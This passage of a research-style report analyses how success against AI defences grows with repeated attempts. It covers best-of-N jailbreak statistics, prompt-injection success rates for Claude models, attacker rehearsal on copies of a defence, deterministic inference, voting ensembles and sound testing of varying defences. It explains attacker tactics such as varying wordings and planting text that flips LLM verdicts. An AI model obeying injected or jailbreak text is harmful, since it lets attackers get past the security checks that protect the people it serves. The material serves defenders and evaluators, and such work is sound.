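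The same arithmetic applies to an attacker's choice of words. Suppose one wording in ten works half the time and the others never work. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it ten times has about a 10% chance of success, but one who picks a new wording each time has a 40% chance. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes the general point that attempts count only if they differ, either because the attacker varies the input or because the target or its defence varies. Sending identical text 100 times to a deterministic system counts as one attempt.

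### Best-of-N jailbreaking and its power law

Best-of-N jailbreaking combines both kinds of variation. The attacker makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and sends new versions until one works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests. They succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% when they sent Claude each original request once. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but later researchers have used the data to study how success grows with the number of attempts.

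Repeated attempts succeeded only partly because the models' answers vary at random. With 500 attempts on three of the text models, varying the wording succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the original. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes the random draw, reduced the final success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model, so most of the successful attacks would still have worked against a defender who did this.

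Hughes and colleagues also sent again versions of prompts that had already worked. At a temperature of 1, these worked again 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. At a temperature of 0, a version tended either to keep working or to keep failing.

The success rate roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate after N attempts) ≈ a × N^(−b)

When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests that still fail. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides that share by the same number, which is about 2.5 if b is 0.4. With that value of b, if 24% of requests still fail after 100 attempts, about 9.5% still fail after 1,000.

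That is much slower than the repeated-attempt formula predicts for a single request. A request with a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 13% chance of failing 100 times in a row and almost no chance of failing 1,000 times. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the varying difficulty of the requests. The easy ones succeed early, and those that remain are increasingly hard.

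The simplest case is a set of requests whose chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share that resists k attempts is:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

Every request in this set follows the fast formula, but the average chance that a request is still unbroken falls more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. After 99 attempts, 1% of the requests have still not succeeded, mostly ones whose chance of success per attempt is below a few per cent. More generally, if the number of requests with a chance near p is proportional to p^(b − 1) when p is small, the share that has not succeeded after k attempts falls as k^(−b). When b is smaller, more requests are nearly impossible to break and the attacker progresses more slowly.

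Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against the Best-of-N data. Individual requests followed the fast formula, while the averages for most models followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average success rate rose faster. Hughes and colleagues had succeeded with every request on that model within their budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in its average.

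### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running thousands of attempts on every case is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method called SABER to predict the result from a smaller test. The tester makes n attempts on each request and counts the successes. SABER then fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters, α and β, to those counts. The curve estimates how many requests are easy, hard or nearly impossible. In the version that worked best, the prediction for N attempts is:

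predicted rate = 1 − (1 − rate after n) × (n / N)^α

Here α plays the same part as b in the power law. If an attack succeeds on 70% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is:

1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.4 = 88%

Feng and colleagues tested all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The average error was 12.04 points when they instead estimated p separately for each request and put it into the repeated-attempt formula.

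The simpler method never overestimated the rate and usually gave a figure well below it, because it treats a request that fails every time in testing as one that can never succeed. For example, a request with a 0.5% chance of succeeding per attempt has a 61% chance of failing all 100 times. The tester would then estimate its chance as zero, even though it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Testers can therefore overestimate the rate by averaging the cases too early, or underestimate it by taking a run of failures as proof that a case is safe.

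The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaks, but did better by the 15th. A company that tests each attack only once could therefore prioritize the one that is less dangerous over repeated attempts.

SABER's fitted curve describes one set of requests, one attack, one model and one judge, so changing any of them requires a new test. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the curve's shape. Biroli counts new wordings separately from repeated answers to the same wording, and finds that the exponent b drifts as attempts increase. In Biroli's model, nearly unbreakable requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies, so the share of requests that resist would fall faster and faster. A forecast with a fixed exponent would therefore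 underestimate a very persistent attacker's success.

SABER's predictions were too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, though mostly by 3 points or less. Biroli's model, fitted to up to 100 wordings, predicted results for up to 10,000. But Biroli tested it on five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly varied the prompts by adding noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model. An outsider can't do this to a model that a company hosts. SABER's evidence is more relevant to attackers who make hundreds of attempts, while the dispute matters more for those who make many thousands.

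### Published rates for prompt injection

These studies mostly measured jailbreaks, but similar figures exist for prompt injection. The Decoder reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. The measured rates rose more slowly than they would have if every case had carried the same risk:

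| Attempts | Measured success rate | If every case had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The two columns are close at 10 attempts and far apart at 100, evidently because some cases were much harder than others or because attempts on the same case tended to fail together. Someone who had only the first-attempt rate might have expected attacks to succeed in nearly every case by the hundredth attempt, but they had still failed in more than a third. Taking 4.7% as the whole risk from a persistent attacker would have been a much larger error.

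The attacker's success rate also depends on what the model is doing. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

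Later models have done much better. The Decoder gives a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. That figure leaves room for quite different results after 100 attempts. If all the risk lies in 2% of cases that fall quickly, the rate will stay near 2%. If every case carries the same small risk, it will reach:

1 − 0.98^(100/15) = 12.6%

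If the chance is fixed for each case and attempts are independent, the true rate must lie between these two values. Publishing the rate for two or three different numbers of attempts would narrow this range considerably.

Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, as its most robust model up to then on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

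Comparable figures for other companies' models are harder to find. In February, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer publishing them. The Decoder's account of the Opus 4.5 tests gives rates as high as 92% for models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but not the number of attempts. The lack of a figure isn't evidence that a model is safer, though a developer that publishes its rates may look worse than one that doesn't.

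### Hidden verdicts and failed attempts

Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can read each answer and stop at the first success. An attacker who sends a hostile request to a company's website sees the server's reply but not the verdict of the LLM that reads the log, so they can't tell which wording worked or when to stop. Sometimes the attacker can learn the verdict from its effects, such as when a malicious program connects back to its owner or a stolen account still works.

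Failed attempts can also lead the defender to respond. Let r be the probability that a failed attempt prompts a response that ends the attack. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes: it succeeds, with probability p; it fails and the defender ends the attack, with probability (1 − p) × r; or neither happens and the attacker tries again. An attacker who never gives up succeeds with probability:

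p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

For an attack that works 2% of the time, the results are:

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attack | Chance that the attacker ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |

Even an occasional response therefore removes much of the benefit of persistence. The value of r varies greatly between settings. Public websites receive hostile requests constantly, and blocking the source address may only make the attacker switch to another. Inside a network, a single confirmed alert can lead the SOC to disable the stolen account and search the rest of the network for the intruder.

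The attacker's goal also affects the calculation. One wrong verdict may be enough to get a malicious software package installed, but an intruder who triggers ten alerts may need the SOC to dismiss all ten. The best of the five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared missed about 40% of attack alerts. If misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be:

0.4^10 = 0.01%

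The misses are unlikely to be independent, since those agents tended to dismiss alerts when their searches found nothing. If the same records are missing for all ten alerts, the agent may dismiss all of them. This correlation helps an attacker who needs a series of misses but hurts one who needs only a single miss, because after one failed attempt the next will probably fail too.

The evidence suggests that verdicts are strongly correlated when an attacker simply resends an item. In the *Agent Skills in the Wild* tests, for example, few package classifications changed between identical runs. More runs would probably have changed a few more, but most packages looked like the cases in system B that repetition doesn't affect. Verdicts varied more in some other security tests, such as those in *MARS*, so a defender can't assume that resending is useless. Changing the wording gives the attacker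 a better chance of a different verdict and usually takes little effort.

### Rehearsal and many attackers

An attacker can avoid leaving evidence by rehearsing on a copy of the defence, where they see every verdict and failed attempts alert no one. The operator of the Sophos testing laboratory did this with EDR products, and an attacker can do much the same with an LLM that anyone can download or rent.

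If the defence is deterministic and the copy is exact, an item that gets through in rehearsal will also get through in the real attack. If the defence varies, one success could be luck, but it still tells the attacker something. Suppose 10% of wordings work 30% of the time and the other 90% work 1% of the time. A random wording has a 3.9% chance. Among wordings that have succeeded once in rehearsal, the share of good ones is:

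(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 77%

A wording that has succeeded once works again about 23% of the time, roughly six times the original chance. The attacker can retest such wordings to discard those that succeeded by luck, then make a single real attempt. Variation in the defence's answers slows this preparation, because the attacker has to test each wording several times. It also means the attacker can't be certain the real attempt will work, though having practised is still an advantage.

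A defender is better protected when the attacker has only a poor copy of its system. The attacker may not know the company's prompt, which records its LLM can search or what other checks it runs. In tests by McFadden and colleagues, fewer than half of the altered files that fooled substitute malware detectors also fooled the real ones without further changes. Widely sold products are easier to copy than a system a company has built or heavily adapted, though an attacker who has already broken in may be able to read the prompt.

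Attackers can also spread their attempts over many targets. If an attacker sends the same malicious email to 1,000 companies whose filters each have a 2% chance of passing it, an average of 20 will let it through. The number will usually be close to 20 if the filters err independently, but if all the companies use the same deterministic filter, either all of them will let the email through or none will. Variation between filters therefore makes it less likely that every company lets the email through, but more likely that at least one does.

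If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, a company faces the same 64% risk of at least one success from 50 unrelated attackers who each try once as from one attacker who tries 50 times. Blocking one of the 50 attackers after a failed attempt doesn't stop the other 49, unless the company uses what it learned from that attempt to recognise them.

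## Removing, averaging and adding randomness

When an AI defence's verdicts vary, a persistent attacker gets extra chances, but testing an attack in advance becomes less reliable. Defenders can remove the variation, average it out by taking a majority vote over several verdicts, or add more on purpose. Researchers can now make an LLM's output fully repeatable, though the model runs moderately slower. Voting reduces chance errors, but it works poorly when the verdicts share the same mistakes, and it can help an attacker whose planted text makes most of them wrong.

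### Making inference repeatable

Even at temperature 0, verdicts can change because servers add numbers in a different order when the batch of requests changes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes how to keep the order the same. The lab rewrote some kernels, the small programs that do a GPU's arithmetic, to divide a request's numbers the same way whatever else is in the batch. For example, one kernel always splits 1,000 stored tokens into three groups of 256 and one of 232, even when another split would be faster.

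The lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. With standard software, it got 80 different answers. All matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 of the 1,000 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds, 62% longer, with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34% overhead for SGLang, a widely used program for running LLMs.

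These kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking the output afterwards. The server generates tokens at full speed, then the same model recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the server keeps everything before it, substitutes the recomputed token and continues from there. Users receive only checked tokens. In a test with 11 requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second in its repeatable mode, while LLM-42 ran at 911.

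Another approach keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches of 256 places, filling any unused places with blanks. In tests of 32 prompts on each of three large models, every prompt produced the same output alone as in a batch of 32. CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than fixed-order kernels. It suits busy servers, but a SOC that ran its own model and sent it one alert at a time would use most of the computation on blanks.

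*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the position and padding of the request that needs protection. All output pairs then matched when the other requests in the batch changed, compared with 52.59% under ordinary padding. The version that generates answers in batches took less than 1% longer than standard batching in PyTorch, a general machine-learning library. Controlling the batch is not always enough, because Qi and colleagues also found that an H100 GPU could give different answers to a prompt processed alone until they turned off one of its attention routines.

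Some developers now build repeatability into their models' software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes fixed-order kernels for training and use, with what the paper calls minimal overhead. Speed is therefore becoming a weaker reason to accept variation, at least for companies that run their own models.

### What a replay can show

With repeatable inference, an investigator can rerun the LLM on an alert it wrongly dismissed and get the same answer. The investigator can then delete a suspicious note from the log entry and rerun the LLM. If the verdict changes, deleting the note must have caused the change, because the same input always gives the same answer.

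The replay has to use the same model, hardware, software and number format. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes to any of these. A SOC that replaces its GPUs after an incident may therefore be unable to reproduce the verdict. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to offer a repeatable mode and keep old versions available. In vLLM, another program that runs LLMs, repeatability is an option that may reduce performance, according to the *Batch Invariance* documentation. To replay an agent's work, the SOC also needs to save the results of every search, since the logs may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

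The drawback of removing randomness is that an attack that gets past the defence once will do so again, as with fixed malware detectors. However, an attacker gains nothing by resending an item that has failed.

### Voting with one model

Suppose an LLM wrongly dismisses a hostile item with probability e. If the SOC asks five times and takes the majority verdict, the verdict is wrong when at least three answers are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability is:

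10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

With an error rate of 20%, this gives 5.8%. If planted text raises the rate to 60%, it gives 68%, so the vote now helps the attacker:

| Number of votes | Each vote has a 20% chance of being wrong | Each vote has a 60% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 68% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 73% |

Voting can also make resending less useful. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defence instead takes the majority of five answers on each attempt, that chance falls to 45%, but the defender has to generate five times as many answers. Both calculations assume that every answer is independent.

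Repeated answers from one model often aren't independent. If a model always gets the same 20% of items wrong, taking a majority vote over more runs won't correct those errors. *MARS* compared two runs of direct malware classification on 1,759 pairs of records from malicious samples. The two runs gave the same label in 91.8% of the pairs and made the same decision about whether to raise an alert in 98.0%. A third or fourth run would rarely have changed the alert decision, even when that decision was wrong.

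In Tsegai and colleagues' tests on SOC alerts, an agent that took the majority verdict from three investigations missed 122 of the 225 attack alerts (54.2%). Their published totals imply that the same kind of agent missed about 116 when it investigated only once. The single investigations ran at a lower temperature, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows no benefit from voting. The simplest agent, which uses a different method, missed 91 and used less than a fifth as many tokens as the voting agent.

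Repetition is more useful for finding software flaws, because a person or program can check each suspected flaw. Neef and colleagues recommend several runs because their models' results varied so much. A tester can collect every flaw reported in any run, whereas a majority vote would discard a flaw reported in only one.

### Votes from different models

Using different models helps if they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

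P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each miss 20% of hostile items and their errors are unrelated, 4% of items will get past both. Using one of their methods, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those correlations, 9.8% of items would get past two models from the same family and 8.2% would get past two from different families. Choosing the second model from a different family would therefore help only slightly.

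Their measured results were even less encouraging, because mixing model families made no consistent difference. They tested 15 models on true and false claims by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. The claims were not about security, but other studies also find that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more when both are wrong, so a company that picks the most accurate models may get less variety than it expects.

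*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much a larger panel adds. The average correlation between the errors of its nine LLM judges was 0.391. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the equivalent number of independent votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been below one.

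*Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (2026) tested whether a GPT model and a Gemini model could pick out the bug reports that described security problems. Across five datasets, both were right on about 68% to 87% of reports, and only one was right on 10% to 26%. Both were wrong on fewer than 6% of reports in most datasets, but on about 10% in one, including 31 security reports that neither identified. A second model could therefore correct many mistakes if the company had a good way to settle disagreements.

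Models can also share a bias towards the most common answer. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that combining models improved accuracy on samples where the models disagreed. In one dataset, most code was safe and the models leaned towards calling it safe, so they disagreed on only 243 of 2,274 samples and combining them made little overall difference. SOC alerts are similar, since most are harmless.

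Voting among models can fail when they all lack the same evidence. When Eilertsen and colleagues gave several models only an alert and a general overview of the logs, every model called the malicious cases benign, so a vote could not have corrected the error. The models did much better when they could choose further searches, and GPT-5-mini then got every malicious case right.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) expresses this limit as a formula. If all the models are wrong together on a share β of cases, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, five agent designs all missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. At their average miss rate, independent errors would have produced at most about ten shared misses. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five designs did would have caught the other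 199 attacks, or 88.4%, but it would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts. In total, it would have escalated 27.4% of all alerts. The researchers' own design, in which one agent challenges another, caught more attacks and escalated only 18.4% of alerts.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A SOC could ask each of two models, in separate requests, whether an alert is hostile and whether it is harmless. If both models answer yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. This only catches contradictions, so if planted text leads both models to classify an attack as harmless, they can answer both questions consistently and still be wrong.

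### Randomised smoothing

Researchers were adding randomness to security detectors before LLMs became common. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) randomised both the training and the use of intrusion and spam detectors, and reported that this made them harder to evade. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes how an attacker can work out the rules of a fixed majority vote by probing it. The paper's randomised detector sometimes changes its answer when its component models disagree, which gives the attacker less reliable feedback.

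Randomised smoothing goes further and offers a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority verdict. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would be classed as malicious. No change to the original input smaller than R can then alter the majority verdict, where:

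R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p is 90% and σ is 0.5, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The size of a change is the straight-line distance between the original list of numbers and the altered one. A real system has to estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the verdict, so if the detector mistakes malware for a harmless file, smoothing can certify that mistake.

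Like other guarantees that cover only small changes, this one offers little protection against malware. For text, a system can instead classify many random selections of words and take a majority vote. Suppose a log entry has 100 words, each selection contains ten, and an attacker can replace five. A random selection avoids all five replaced words 58% of the time, so the attack can lower the share of "malicious" votes by at most 42 percentage points. It therefore cannot overturn a "malicious" verdict that originally had more than 92% of the votes. But if the attacker replaces 20 words, only 9.5% of selections avoid them all and the guarantee disappears. A fake note from the security team could easily be that long. The model may also struggle to recognise an attack from ten scattered words.

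*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the randomness itself provides the protection. It compared ordinary smoothing with a version that used the same noise every time. With about five or more noisy copies, the two resisted attacks on small photographs equally well. The protection came from averaging over the copies, and fresh noise only gave attackers another chance when they sent the same image again.

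Their results were less clear for another defence, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a second model. The original classified 88% of attacked images correctly, but the version with fixed noise classified only 67% correctly. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns matched the original, so some variation helped but very little was needed.

The attackers in these comparisons could see inside the models. Many people attacking a SOC can only send queries, and Lucas and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness helps against such attackers. The experiments also used images, so they are weak evidence about how a randomised malware detector or log-reading LLM would perform.

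### Changing the model or prompt

A defender can also vary the model, the prompt or the surrounding software, so that an attack prepared for one version may fail against the next. How well this works depends on how often attacks carry over. In *CounterSteer* (2026), people wrote prompt injections for email assistants, and some teams sent the same text to two models. Text that had worked on one model worked on the other in 14.3% of cases. *INFUSE* (2026) tested changes to the software around the model. Of 456 attacks that had succeeded against one coding agent, 22.4% also worked in Claude Code or Codex.

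Attacks developed against strong models work on other models much more often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. Changing the model is therefore less likely to stop an attacker who can practise on the most robust models.

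Suppose an attacker has perfected an attack on model A, and the defender also has models B and C. The defender can pick one model at random for each item or take a majority vote of all three. If the attack's chances against B and C are independent, its success rate is:

| Chance that the attack works on B, and on C | Always use A | Pick one at random | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 43% | 28% |
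| 60% | 100% | 73% | 84% |

Voting is better than picking a model at random when attacks rarely carry over between models, and worse when they usually do. Random choice also lets an attacker who keeps resending the item eventually reach model A. If B and C are less accurate than A on ordinary attacks, using them may hurt the defender more than the variety helps.

Changing models on a schedule avoids the problem with resending. A SOC could use one repeatable configuration for a week, record it, then switch to another. Investigators could still replay any verdict, and a bypass would last only until the next change unless it also worked on the new configuration. The SOC would need to test every configuration, though, because a patient attacker could wait for the weakest.

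A failed attack can also help the defender. *CounterSteer* replayed attacks written for other models against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. In 73% of 1,432 failures, gpt-oss quoted the attacker's request while refusing it. A security operations centre could use such answers as alerts.

### The case against a single fixed answer

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers shouldn't make identical output the default goal. An LLM assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a test that always takes the most probable one hides the rest. A model may look safe in such a test but give a dangerous answer in one run out of a hundred when it samples at random.

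Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means the output is identical every time. Distributional reproducibility means each answer appears about as often in one set of runs as in the next. Semantic stability means the wording can vary but the meaning stays the same. For most alerts, a SOC needs semantic stability, since two differently worded explanations do no harm if the verdict is the same and both are accurate. An investigator reconstructing a particular mistake needs bitwise determinism.

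The argument about hidden behaviour applies most strongly to testing a system once at temperature 0 when it will run at a higher temperature. It applies less to repeatable computation, which doesn't require a temperature of 0. Zhao and colleagues got identical outputs at a temperature of 0.6 by fixing the seed and tying the random numbers to each request. A SOC could do the same and record the seed for every alert. An investigator could then replay a mistaken answer and run the alert with 100 other seeds to estimate how likely the mistake was.

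Using a new seed for every request also gives an attacker another chance each time they resend an item. If the SOC instead calculates the seed from the item and a secret key, identical items always get the same answer, but an attacker without the key still can't fully rehearse on a copy of the defence. This stops only exact repeats, because changing a single character produces a new seed and another chance of success.

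## Testing a defence whose answers vary

Testers can estimate how often a SOC's system will miss attacks it hasn't seen yet by testing it on a large enough sample of attacks, but not by replaying one alert. The estimate applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and an attacker can look for others.

### What a run of passes can show

Suppose a system misses each hostile item with probability p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

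highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a single trial, this gives 95%. One passing run therefore rules out very little, since even a system that misses nine attacks in ten will pass 10% of the time. For 300 trials without a miss, the formula gives:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 1.0%

If a system misses nothing in about 300 trials, testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%, which could still mean missing about 100 of every 10,000 hostile items. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this limit, so a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. Testers who want to allow for one miss need 473 trials to support a claim of 1%.

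Testers have to fix these numbers in advance. A system with a miss rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing the 300-trial test. If a careless vendor runs the whole test up to 20 times and reports only a pass, the chance of getting one rises to 63%.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system will do its job to a stated standard. "Misses at most 1% of attacks" is too vague for this purpose. For an LLM that reads web-server logs, a usable claim might have these parts:

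| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Label hostile requests in the company's web logs as malicious |
| Attacker | An outsider who writes the requests but can't see the verdicts |
| Number of attempts | Up to ten requests for each attack |
| Serving context | A named model version, prompt, temperature, chip and serving program |
| Tolerated failure rate | At most 1% of attacks get a benign verdict on any of the ten requests |
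| Confidence | 95% |

Each trial is one attack with ten requests, so 300 trials take 3,000 requests. Sending only one request per attack would test a weaker claim. If each request independently had a 1% chance of a benign verdict, an attacker who sent ten would have a 9.6% chance of getting at least one. The SOC needs a separate claim about false alarms, because a system that called every request malicious would pass this test.

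### More cases or more runs

When answers vary, testers can spend their budget on new cases or on repeated runs of the same ones. Suppose they run each of n cases r times and average the results. The variance of that average, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true rate, is:

s_between² / n + s_within² / (n r)

The first term comes from differences between cases, since some attacks are harder to detect than others. The second comes from differences between the defence's answers when the same case is run repeatedly. Running each case more times shrinks only the second term, while adding more cases shrinks both.

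Take a system that misses half the time on a tenth of cases and never on the rest. Its average miss rate is 5%, s_between² is 0.0225 and s_within² is 0.025. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is then:

| Cases | Runs per case | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 points |
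| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7 points |

With 100 cases, the error cannot fall below 1.5 points, however many times each case is run. Running a thousand cases once each gives a much smaller error for a hundredth of the work in the third row. Repeated runs still show which cases get varying answers, which testers need to know to estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve. A sensible compromise is to run a large set of cases once and a random subset many times.

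The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Testers learn little more from a hundred variants of one malware family than from a few. Nearly all of Tsegai and colleagues' 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules, so they covered much less variety than 225 independent alerts would.

### Studies of single-run testing

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), a December 2025 study revised in October 2026, measured how often a single run is misleading. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

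Larsen compared single responses from one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, with the majority label from all 20 responses. The two disagreed on about 7.5% of requests overall, with 1.3% disagreement at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. Taking the majority of three responses reduced the overall figure to 4.9%, and taking the majority of ten reduced it to 2.2%.

Agreement with the majority is a poor measure of risk, though. If a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the majority label is "refusal", and three runs will usually give the same label. But an attacker may need the model to comply only once. The three runs Larsen recommends are therefore reasonable for finding a model's usual behaviour, but far too few to rule out rare failures.

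The judge caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0. At that setting, the model gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those sets.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) collected 100 responses to each prompt at each temperature. The share of unsafe or otherwise failed responses was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples substantially underestimates the risk.

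A few runs can miss failures on an individual prompt, since one that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs. Running every prompt once still gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. The 5.5% failure rate at temperature 0 doesn't show how much the answers varied, because a model that failed on the same few prompts every time could produce the same figure.

### Why attack success rates often can't be compared

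Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published attack success rates often measure different things, so a lower rate may not tell a buyer which of two defences is stronger. One paper they examined reported 89% for its own jailbreak method against Llama 2 13B and 31% for an older method. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the older one had only one. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

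Chouldechova and colleagues then tried requests without a jailbreak on the smaller Llama 2 7B. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had an 88% success rate on that model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap isn't exact, but much of the best jailbreak's apparent power may have come from repeated attempts.

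Errors by the judge can also make equally safe models look different. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is:

h × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models. On the first model, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal that its errors caused the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method.

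The test items may be wrong too. One set of supposedly forbidden requests included a question about using adult dating apps. If a model answers that question, the attack success rate rises even though the model has done nothing unsafe.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied randomness in the judge, using four jailbreak methods and five open models. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered jailbreak success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 had a larger effect. With ten verdicts required, it lowered success rates by 15 to 54 points, and one method's rate fell from 86% to 32%.

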